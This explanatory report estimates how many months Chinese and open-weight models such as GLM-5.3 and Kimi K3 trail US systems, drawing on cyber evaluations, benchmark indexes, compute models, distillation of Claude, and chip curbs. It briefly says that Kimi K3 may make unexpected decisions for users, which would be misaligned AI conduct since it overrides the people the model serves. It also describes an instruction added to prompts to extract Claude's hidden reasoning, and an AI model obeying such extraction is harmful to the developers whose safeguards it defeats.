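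The evaluators' findings on GLM-5.2 agree well. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* placed it in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were four to six months older, but found it less reliable. Like AISI, Irregular found that GLM-5.2 was weak in long attacks. It often completed the early stages but failed to finish, and it solved none of the challenges in Irregular's two long-horizon tests. AISI and Irregular don't answer to the US Commerce Department, so their agreement with CAISI's four-month figure makes political bias an unlikely explanation for that result.

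AISI's summary figure of four to seven months comes from GLM-5.2, the better of the two open models it tested. V4 Pro did worse in the simulated networks. On The Last Ones, it did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had been behind the cyber frontier even at its release. The frontier must therefore have passed V4 Pro's level more than seven months before V4 Pro came out.

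AISI's earlier figure of six to ten months was for open models released between January and September 2025. The short tasks give the fairest comparison with that figure, because AISI used only 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could compare new results with old ones. On these tasks, the two 2026 models were four and five months behind, so the improvement looks real. But the evidence for it comes from only two new models and from older tests that AISI ran internally. AISI thinks its figures slightly understate open models' abilities, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

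Progress continued after GLM-5.2. According to CAISI, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 21 percent for GLM-5.2. Z.ai then released GLM-5.3 in August, and it completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that CAISI, in an assessment published on 17 September, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

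Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag disagree more than those for GLM-5.2. CAISI put it around four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. A month later, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months, which Barry explains in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. They used a cyber version of the ECI. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes an earlier use of this scale, which combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test whether a model can build working attacks.

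The difference of two or three months matters because of its timing. If both estimates count back from August, four months leads to April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large jumps in cyber capability. Six to seven months leads to January or February, before those jumps. The estimates therefore imply different answers about whether an open-weight model had reached the new level by August.

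Other evidence is mixed. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12 percent of attempts and Mythos in 14 percent, which suggests that GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up. But Anthropic sells competing models and has argued for restricting access to the most capable ones, so independent results would be more convincing. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 each. In Irregular's simulated attacks, however, GLM-5.3 was far behind the newest closed models. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test.

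GLM-5.3 may have caught up with Mythos in building individual attacks but not in carrying out long operations. That would fit the results for GLM-5.2, which was closer to the frontier on AISI's short tasks than in AISI's simulated networks. It would not explain Epoch AI's longer estimate, because the benchmarks on Epoch's cyber scale mostly measure the ability to build attacks. Evaluators could settle the question by running GLM-5.3, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on the same new tasks, with the same budgets and with no code that the models could have memorised.

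## Kimi K3: one model with several lags

On 16 July 2026, a month before GLM-5.3 came out, Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Within days, some commentators had placed it level with the US frontier and others half a year behind. Both views had some support, because K3 beat every US model on one test and trailed a seven-month-old US model on another.

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), it uses 104 billion of them and 16 of its 896 experts for each token. When Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, K3 became the largest open-weight model, compared with 1.6 trillion parameters for V4 Pro and 753 billion for GLM-5.2.

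Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), claims about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, which presumably means that K3's recipe reaches the same performance with 40 percent of the compute. If the compute behind notable models grows 4.1-fold a year, that gain equals nearly eight months of compute growth. But the figure combines changes to the architecture with better data and training, so it does not isolate the architecture's contribution. It also compares K3 only with K2, and US laboratories will have improved their recipes too.

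### First in web design, far behind in hard mathematics

| Test | Kimi K3 | US models | K3's lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Arena: Frontend | 1,679 | 1,631 (Claude Fable 5) | None, K3 leads |
| Artificial Analysis index | 57 | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| ECI, preliminary | 155.5 | 160 (Claude Fable 5) | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| The Last Ones, average step out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 (leading models) | Probably under 8 |
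| ExploitBench | 32.2% | 76.2% (leading models) | No direct estimate |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 39% | Close to 90% (some models) | Probably over 7 |

Code Arena: Frontend ranks models by people's votes on the web pages and interfaces the models build. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 was the first Chinese model to lead the ranking. If the ratings use the usual scale, K3's 48-point lead over Fable 5 means voters would prefer K3's work about 57 percent of the time. The article also gives K3's score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. scaling01 adds that on FrontierMath K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

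The cyber results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3's hosting arrangements limited the two institutes to a few tests. On ExploitBench, K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, which lets an attacker take over the target. The leading US models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated network in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable US models did so in six and seven. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores, including 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2.

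The institutes compared K3 with the newest US models, so these results show the gap in capability but not how many months K3 lags. GLM-5.2's results give a rough upper limit on the lag. In AISI's earlier tests, GLM-5.2 got about as far into the network attack as Claude Opus 4.5. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 was not quite eight months old when K3 appeared, so K3's lag on this test was probably less than eight months. On AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was just over five months old in July. If K3 also beats GLM-5.2 on those tasks, its lag there is at most about five months. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, AISI planned to run those tasks on K3 once its weights were public.

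The strongest claims about K3 relied on tests on which it did well. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cites Arena's votes, including a general text ranking that has K3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* gives K3's rank on the Artificial Analysis index and reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, wrote that China had caught up. thezvi's *On Kimi K3* rejects the Axios headline and estimates that the overall lag is at least four months and most likely six.

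### From scores to months

scaling01 calculated K3's lag on both the Artificial Analysis index and the ECI. The bracket in the table counts back from K3's release to the frontier models just above and just below it in score, and the last row compares trend lines for the leading US and Chinese releases.

| | Artificial Analysis index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| K3's score | 57 | 155.5 |
| Frontier model just below | Claude Opus 4.8, 49 days older | GPT-5.3 Codex, 161 days older |
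| Frontier model just above | Claude Fable 5, 37 days older | GPT-5.4 Pro, 133 days older |
| Bracket in months | 1.22 to 1.61 | 4.37 to 5.29 |
| Interpolated lag in months | 1.48 | 5.27 |
| Lag between trend lines in months | 2.89 | 6.08 |

On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored 57, a quarter of the way from Opus 4.8's 56 to Fable 5's 60. Anthropic released those two models 12 days apart, so the interpolated frontier reached K3's level three days after Opus 4.8's release. That was 46 days, or 1.5 months, before K3's release. scaling01's slightly lower figure is probably based on unrounded scores.

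Epoch AI had not yet published an ECI score for K3, so scaling01 estimated one from K3's Artificial Analysis score, using models that have both scores. A straight line fitted badly because the Artificial Analysis index stops at 100, while ECI has no upper limit. scaling01 therefore transformed the Artificial Analysis scores with the logit function, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score divided by 100. This cut the average error by 37 percent and gave K3 an estimated ECI of 158.3.

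After Epoch AI's first benchmark results for K3 came out, scaling01 combined them with some of Moonshot's own results and directly calculated a score of 155.5. This estimate is not an official Epoch AI score, and more results could change it.

The bracket of 4.4 to 5.3 months looks more precise than it is. K3's score has a 90 percent interval of 153.9 to 158.2, a range that would take the frontier almost four months to cover at the 14 points a year measured by Epoch AI. Even a tiny change in score could also move the bracket. scaling01 placed K3 just above GPT-5.3 Codex, but Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 list GPT-5.3 Codex at 155.9. If K3 is just below that model instead, the lag is at least 5.3 months.

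On both indexes, the trend lines give a longer lag than the bracket, but apparently for different reasons. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 seems to have beaten the Chinese trend, so its lag is only about half the distance between the lines. A month earlier, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the same index, much closer to the trend. scaling01 leaves open whether K3 broke the trend or was an outlier.

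K3 is exactly on the Chinese trend line on the ECI, as thezvi points out, so the difference must come from the US line. The US line passed 155.5 points in mid-January, about 6.1 months before K3's release. The first US model at roughly that level, GPT-5.3 Codex, came out three and a half weeks later. A fitted line can reach a level before any model does because it is drawn through all the releases at once. An exceptionally strong later model, such as Mythos Preview, can also tilt the line without changing the bracket.

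### Why the two indexes disagree

K3's interpolated lag is almost four months longer on the ECI than on the Artificial Analysis index. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index's weight, and K3 is good at both. K3's preliminary ECI is also based on competition mathematics, FrontierMath, factual questions and chess puzzles.

The discarded estimate of 158.3 is the ECI score that a typical model with K3's Artificial Analysis score would have. K3's calculated score is 2.8 points lower, equivalent to about 2.4 months of frontier progress. K3's particular strengths and weaknesses therefore seem to explain more than half of the difference between its two lags. The rest probably arises because the indexes also rank US models differently. K3 is not an outlier, however, because its calculated score falls within the estimate's 80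 percent interval of 154.5 to 162.0.

### Is K3 on the same path?

The ECI trend is the best evidence that it is. Someone who knew nothing about K3 could have predicted its overall score by drawing a line through earlier Chinese releases. Its lag is also within the 4 to 14 months that Epoch AI found for Chinese models since 2023.

However, this supports only the weak reading of the common-trajectory hypothesis. K3's capabilities do not match the frontier at any single date, which counts against the strong reading. Its mathematics would place it before December 2025, but no US model had matched its web design by July 2026.

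Moonshot also made an unusually large increase in model size to stay on the trend, giving K3 almost three times as many parameters as Kimi K2.6. thezvi thinks the increase explains many of K3's gains and that Moonshot will need a while before it can make such a jump again. If so, the next Chinese models could fall below the trend even if nothing else changes.

A different explanation is that Moonshot had other priorities. It presents K3 as a model for long coding projects, knowledge work and reasoning, and acknowledges that K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with a noticeable gap in user experience. Of the 35 benchmarks in its announcement, 24 test vision or agent tasks, and none tests hacking or research mathematics. This list is weak evidence of priorities, since developers also tend to leave out tests on which they do badly. Moonshot provides more convincing evidence by admitting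 a side effect of the training. It says it emphasised long, difficult tasks, so K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous.

Z.ai's next release, GLM-5.3, is better evidence that a developer's priorities can shape a model's strengths and weaknesses. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, but went through more post-training. By Z.ai's own figures, reported in My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, this raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. A low cyber score can therefore reflect what a developer has trained a model to do rather than a limit of its base model. K3's weakness in hacking might have the same cause, although The Decoder suggests that it could also come from distilling Claude models, whose safeguards block hacking requests. There is no comparable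 evidence about K3's weakness in mathematics.

Critics also suspect that Moonshot tuned K3 to visible tests. thezvi expects it to do better on benchmarks than in practical use. scaling01 notes that the abilities measured by the Artificial Analysis index are well known and easy to improve with reinforcement learning. But K3 has both strong and weak results on public tests, and the same is true of private ones:

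| | K3 near or at the top | K3 far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Public tasks | AutomationBench | ExploitBench |
| Private tasks | AA-Briefcase | FrontierMath Tier 4 |

AA-Briefcase tests models on realistic office tasks, such as producing spreadsheets from thousands of files, and all of its data are private. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives K3 a rating of 1,543 on the benchmark, second only to Fable 5 at 1,574 and 727 points above Kimi K2.6. Moonshot's own agent software does not seem to have inflated K3's coding scores much. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, K3 scored 67.5 with that software and 67.3 with a standard alternative.

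K3's results therefore vary more with the kind of task than with whether the questions are public, which favors the explanation based on priorities. Moonshot could still have tuned K3 more broadly, by training it on thousands of tasks that resemble the popular agent benchmarks. That would also raise its score on a private test of office work. The higher score would reflect a real improvement for people who need such work done, and would mislead only those who took it as a sign of ability in other fields.

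K3's scores also don't reflect how much time and computation it needs. Moonshot's benchmark results are for K3 at maximum reasoning effort. On AA-Briefcase, K3 took nearly an hour per task on average and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. On the broader Artificial Analysis index it was cheaper, at $0.94 per task compared with $1.80 for Opus 4.8 and $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). GLM-5.2 cost $0.32. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that, unlike DeepSeek's R1, K3 was not priced as a cheap substitute for US models. scaling01 argues that lags based on scores alone are too short because they leave out model size and efficiency.

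### Chinese releases up to December 2026

Other Chinese developers soon challenged K3. A month after K3's announcement, Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 scored 66.9 on DeepSWE, almost as much as K3, with about a quarter of the parameters. GLM-5.3's reported ExploitBench score was far higher than K3's. By late October, models from Z.ai and DeepSeek had moved up the industry's rankings, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026).

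Moonshot responded on 24 October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with much more post-training. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, Moonshot reports 65.7 percent, compared with 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra (The Tribune, *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*). news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports a larger gap in computer-aided design, where K3.1 Pro scored 92.7 percent and both US models about 96. It warns that nobody had independently checked Moonshot's results.

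Moonshot also says it fixed one of K3's weaknesses. Artificial Analysis had found that K3 answered more factual questions correctly than K2.6, but that its hallucination rate rose from 39 to 51 percent. On a different test of how often models make up answers, Moonshot reports that the error rate fell from 23.4 percent for K3 to 8.3 percent for K3.1 Pro.

In cyber, by contrast, Moonshot held the new model back on purpose. According to Mint, the company removed cyber-related data and training environments, and K3.1 Pro scored 81 percent on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these restrictions. Part of any cyber lag measured for K3.1 Pro will therefore be deliberate, and treating the whole lag as a limit of Moonshot's ability would overestimate how far behind the company is.

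On 23 November, Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, which uses a design called a Loop Transformer. The model runs 28 of its layers twice, adding depth without adding parameters. Z.ai claims that this makes a model of about 750 billion parameters as capable as one with two to three trillion (Mynavi News, *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か*, 2026). That would put GLM-5.4 in K3's class at about a quarter of the size. The design mainly reduces memory use, because the second pass still takes computation.

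Z.ai published no benchmark results to support the claim at launch, and it admits that GLM-5.4 tends to reason for too long. In one early independent test, GLM-5.4 took 431 minutes, compared with 109 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and used about 15 times as many tokens, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*. Neither K3.1 Pro nor GLM-5.4 came with an independent overall score, so their launches could not show whether K3 had broken the Chinese trend on the Artificial Analysis index.

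Chinese developers also became slower to release their weights. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, and planned the same interval for K3.1 Pro. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights after about two weeks, as promised, but required the largest providers to pass a security review. For GLM-5.4, it set no date, saying only that it would release the weights after completing its safety work. If GLM-5.4 is as good as Z.ai claims, Chinese models will have a shorter lag than open-weight models until its weights are released.

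## Distillation and chip limits: what happens when followers lose access

The leading US laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. Yet Kimi K3 was only about five months behind the frontier on the ECI. One explanation is that a follower needs less computing power because it can build on the leader's work. In autumn 2026, US companies made their models harder to distil, and the US government restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. If followers depend on distillation and those chips, their lag should grow in 2027.

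### Why following costs less than leading

ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who keeps up with less effort by riding close behind another, where there is less wind. It calls this drafting and treats distillation as only one form of it.

A follower can skip many of the ideas that the leader tried without success. A breakthrough also shows rivals what is possible, as o1 did. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives another example, from biology. Within seven months, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, knowing little more than the outline of its design. The copy scored 80.3 on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2 for the original, and may have needed about half the compute.

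Followers also read the leaders' papers and hire their staff. But leaders can learn from followers in the same ways, especially from those that publish their weights and methods. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying ideas can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Copying also takes time, because even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

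Leading laboratories pay high prices for new datasets and for training environments, which are simulated tasks a model practises on during reinforcement learning. According to ChinaTalk, suppliers often sell the same material more widely a few months later, at a much lower price.

Distillation lets a follower avoid part of reinforcement learning, because it can train on the successful solutions without running the failed attempts. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies now spend more than half of their computing resources on reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

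Followers also need chips, and China makes few good ones. 80,000 Hours estimates that American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of them legally, including more than a million graphics cards this year that fall just under the export limits, and get others from smugglers. Above all, they rent chips abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with their training data on suitcases full of hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

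### Falling costs help leaders too

Training a model to a given level also gets cheaper for everyone as chips and algorithms improve. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple function:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer invests in computation, f_h converts it into a number of operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance, p. Because both functions improve over time, a given performance needs less investment each year, so more developers can afford it (the access effect), and a given investment buys more performance each year (the performance effect).

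Followers reach old levels of performance through the access effect, while the performance effect moves the leader further ahead. If everyone has the same algorithms and pays the same for chips, the developer that invests most stays ahead. Pilz and colleagues note an exception for tasks with a performance ceiling. Handwriting recognition has been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so leaders can hardly improve on it and others catch up.

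The access effect can be turned into a lag. Suppose a follower has 1/k of the leader's compute, and the compute needed for any given level falls by a factor of g each year. The leader has just reached a new level with C operations. After t years, that level needs only C / g^t operations. The follower has C / k, so it gets there when g^t = k:

t = ln k / ln g

With k = 16, the follower needs 2.5 years if g = 3 and eight months if g = 60. A lag of 6.5 months would require g to be about 170.

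Published estimates of g are far lower than that. The table converts the examples in Pilz and colleagues into yearly rates.

| What became cheaper | Period | Reduction | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for an early level of image recognition | 2012 to 2019 | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Compute for image recognition, later study | 2012 to 2022 | Halved every nine months | 2.5 |
| Price of a model as good as GPT-3, by one company's claim | 2020 to 2022 | 90% | 3.2 |
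| Price of 93% accuracy in image recognition | 2017 to 2021 | Over 99% | 3.8 |

The last two rows reflect cheaper chips as well as better algorithms, so they suit a k that compares spending rather than operations. Three of the four rows concern image recognition, and language models may have improved faster.

DeepSeek's R1 implies a far higher rate of progress. It came out 4.3 months after o1-preview, and Epoch AI estimates that it used a tenth of the compute of o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess. If efficiency alone explained this, efficiency would have to improve about 600-fold a year (g ≈ 600). That is implausible as a general rate, so R1 must have followed so quickly largely because a follower can easily adopt one very valuable idea.

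### From 30 months to 13, and from 13 to six and a half

The model leaves out growth in the follower's own compute. If that compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, and efficiency improves threefold a year, the follower's effective compute grows 4.1 × 3 = 12.3-fold a year. In the formula, 12.3 then replaces g.

| Leader's advantage in compute | Lag if only efficiency improves (g = 3) | Lag if compute also grows 4.1-fold a year |
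|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 15 months | 7 months |
| 5 times | 18 months | 8 months |
| 10 times | 25 months | 11 months |
| 16 times | 30 months | 13 months |

The last figure matches IFP's estimate, reported by ChinaTalk, that the US compute advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP may have calculated it differently, but the agreement shows that an ordinary rate of algorithmic progress is enough to give this figure once growth in compute is included.

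In this model, a leader with 16 times the follower's compute would be 13 months ahead. The actual lag is about 6.5 months, which is what the model would predict if the leader had only four times the follower's compute. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which 80,000 Hours likens to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

A smaller difference in training compute would produce the same lag. The 16-fold figure covers all of a lab's AI compute, and leaders use much of theirs to serve customers and run experiments. As RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues, export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than any single training run. A company short of chips can still concentrate the chips it has on one model and accept fewer experiments and slower service.

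Estimates of the compute advantage also vary. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumes the United States has five times China's compute and forecasts that China will lag by three to six months, partly because each country's chips are divided among many companies and other uses. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

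The measured lag may also be shorter than the true lag. Open models were eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks in the first half of 2026. If that is the true lag, distillation and all other factors together account for only three to five of the 13 months.

### How good are the estimates for distillation?

According to ChinaTalk, IFP started with the 13-month lead implied by compute and used scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1, to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of it. ChinaTalk adds those 6.5 months to a measured lag of about seven months to estimate that the lag without access would be 13 to 14 months.

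ChinaTalk's figure therefore doesn't independently confirm IFP's. It also leaves out the extra two months of US lead from unreleased models and the benefits of drafting other than distillation, both of which ChinaTalk believes exist. Including them would make the lag without access longer than 14 months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted by Hindustan Times, likewise thinks the lag could almost double without distillation, but he starts from a lag of three to six months.

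The R1 experiments are an uncertain basis for such estimates. DeepSeek distilled its own model into smaller ones and had all of its reasoning, which rivals of OpenAI and Anthropic are not supposed to see. The results also differ by subject. Scores for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model trained on R1's outputs appear in Epoch AI's essay:

| Model | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
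| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion parameters | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model almost matched R1 in mathematics but scored a third lower in science. Distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed by several orders of magnitude as measured by MATH, but only several-fold as measured by GPQA. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation might save several-fold across a wide range of abilities, but not tenfold. IFP's factor of four is consistent with that, but so are factors of two and six. In the model above, a factor of two would be worth about three months and a factor of six about nine.

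### Nearly 200 million exchanges

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Toner (2026) told the US Senate. By September its count had risen to nearly 200 million. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the totals for four companies:

| Company | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic | Period |
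|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | June to July |

The totals cover different periods, so they are hard to compare. DeepSeek's total is a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was about half of Alibaba's. The rise since February also doesn't show that distillation grew twelvefold, because Anthropic may have detected a larger share of it.

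According to Anthropic, Alibaba's accounts added a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude reveal its reasoning, and Alibaba then used that reasoning to fine-tune its Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly sent some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, with Moonshot forwarding about 300,000 in ten days. Claude's answers served those customers as well as providing possible training data, so the total is not the size of a training set.

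Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's attributions, and Anthropic gains from restrictions on these competitors. But other US laboratories have made similar accusations, and on 8 September the FBI and other US agencies named six Chinese companies, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry rejected the US government's allegations, saying they had no basis in fact or law. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. Moonshot said this before Anthropic's September report, and the company could have both distilled Claude and improved its architecture.

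Even if the counts are right, they don't show how much the data helped. Z.ai had less than a fortieth as many exchanges as Alibaba, yet it built GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two of the strongest open-weight models of the summer. This suggests that the volume of distillation doesn't determine quality, but the evidence is limited because Anthropic counts only what it detects on Claude. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, adds that Chinese developers can freely distil one another's models, so one company's campaign may benefit all of them.

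The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a consistent lag of a few months fits a cycle of distillation and release better than it fits independent innovation. There is some direct evidence of such a cycle. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected its requests to that model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. But the model of compute and efficiency also gives a constant lag without any distillation, as long as both sides' compute grows at the same rate. The lag has also not been very consistent, since Epoch AI found that it ranged from four to 14 months.

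In testimony to the US Congress, the researcher Kyle Chan accepts that the campaigns are serious, but argues that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese papers describe genuine innovations. For example, DeepSeek could not have derived its more efficient form of attention from Claude's answers.

### Access tightens in autumn 2026

Anthropic announced on 12 October that new safeguards had cut distillers' harvest of reasoning data by 90 to 99 percent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It had closed a loophole for recovering Claude's hidden reasoning, blocked networks of proxy accounts and banned tens of thousands of users. OpenAI says its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. Anthropic's figure comes from internal evaluations, and the company does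 not know how long the safeguards will hold, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

Cutting the data a follower can collect by 99 percent may reduce the benefit by much less. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude. A cut of 90 to 99 percent would still leave a campaign of that size with 1 to 10 billion tokens. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that R1's 800,000 examples contained only about 4 billion tokens.

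Distillers can also work without the hidden reasoning. When a programmer uses Claude through its developer interface, the files Claude edits and the tests it runs remain visible. ChinaTalk points out that a follower can train a model on those actions, check the resulting code automatically and continue with its own reinforcement learning. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

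The restriction on chips came a few weeks later. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report, says that since 19 November data centres outside the United States have needed a licence to give Chinese companies computing power above a set threshold. The threshold is roughly equivalent to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning on 512 similar chips, so reinforcement learning on that scale could continue without a licence, but pretraining a model as large as Kimi K3 would almost certainly require one. Operators that already provided such services have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

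Reuters' unnamed sources describe delays at two companies. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source said safeguards against distillation were partly why it had not done so, and that the chip rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kimi K4 might then appear around mid-2027.

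These accounts are plausible but weak evidence. Companies have reasons to blame foreign restrictions for their own delays. GLM-5.5 is also four times the size of Z.ai's previous models, which could cause delays by itself. The chip rule can't be why Z.ai was already late in November, since the rule had only just taken effect. The estimate for Kimi K4 depends on a complete loss of access, and Moonshot is trying to rent more computing power in Europe.

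According to one source, Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If so, the safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI set Moonshot back by little more than the capability gap between those two companies' models and Google's, which was small in November. One frontier laboratory with weak defences could be enough for distillation to continue.

### What should happen to the lag in 2027?

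The possible explanations for fast catch-up lead to different predictions. The table starts from a lag of about 6.5 months and uses the growth rates from the model above.

| Main reason followers keep up | Expected lag in 2027 | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Up to 13 months by the middle of the year | Developers that distilled most fall back, whatever chips they have |
| Access to chips | About 12 months by December if compute stops growing, 9 to 10 if it doubles in a year | Developers that rented abroad fall back after February |
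| Proven ideas and published methods | Stays at 6 to 7 months | The lag grows only when US laboratories publish and release less |
| Followers' own research | Stays at 6 to 7 months | The lag stays the same even then |

The distillation row assumes that the safeguards work completely and that distillation is worth a factor of four. Even then, the lag would grow by at most one month per month, and only if the follower made no progress at all. If distillation had ended in mid-October, the lag could not have reached 13 months before about the end of April. Data the follower had already collected would delay this further.

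In the chip row, a follower whose compute stops growing still benefits from better algorithms. With g = 3, it advances at 44 percent of the frontier's pace (ln 3 / ln 12.3), so its lag grows by a little more than half a month each month. If its compute doubles in a year, it advances at 71 percent. The nine-month lag projected in Tom's Hardware is therefore compatible with a partial loss of either chips or distillation.

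The two restrictions began within weeks of each other, so if the lag grew, it would be hard to tell which one was responsible. Comparing Chinese developers could help. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. ByteDance also uses Nvidia chips in Norway. The chip rule should therefore hurt ByteDance, but the safeguards should not, whereas Moonshot is exposed to both. If Moonshot fell back and ByteDance did not, that would point to distillation. But ByteDance is far richer and could absorb a loss of chips more easily, so the comparison would need several releases from each.

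Other changes could hide or imitate an effect:

- US laboratories may hold back their best models for longer, which shortens the measured lag.
- Chinese developers may hold back capabilities or releases deliberately, as Moonshot did with hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Chinese companies may replace lost chips. The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in January, but Beijing told its companies to hold off. It could change its mind.
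- China may make better chips itself. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found rapid improvement but major bottlenecks.
- AI may speed up research at the frontier more than elsewhere, which would lengthen the lag even if followers kept all their access.

Because of the last point, a lag of 13 months at the end of 2027 would not by itself prove IFP right. A lag that stayed at six or seven months would be more informative, provided the safeguards and the chip rule had remained effective, because it would mean that neither form of access had helped followers as much as IFP's estimate and the simple model imply.

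### Would followers overtake a leader that slows down?

Opponents of a US slowdown assume that China would continue at its present pace and soon take the lead. David Sacks's claim that every month counts depends on this assumption. ChinaTalk and others reply that when the leader slows down, a follower that learns from it slows down too. Hindustan Times reports a comparison of the follower to a water-skier, who may briefly move faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

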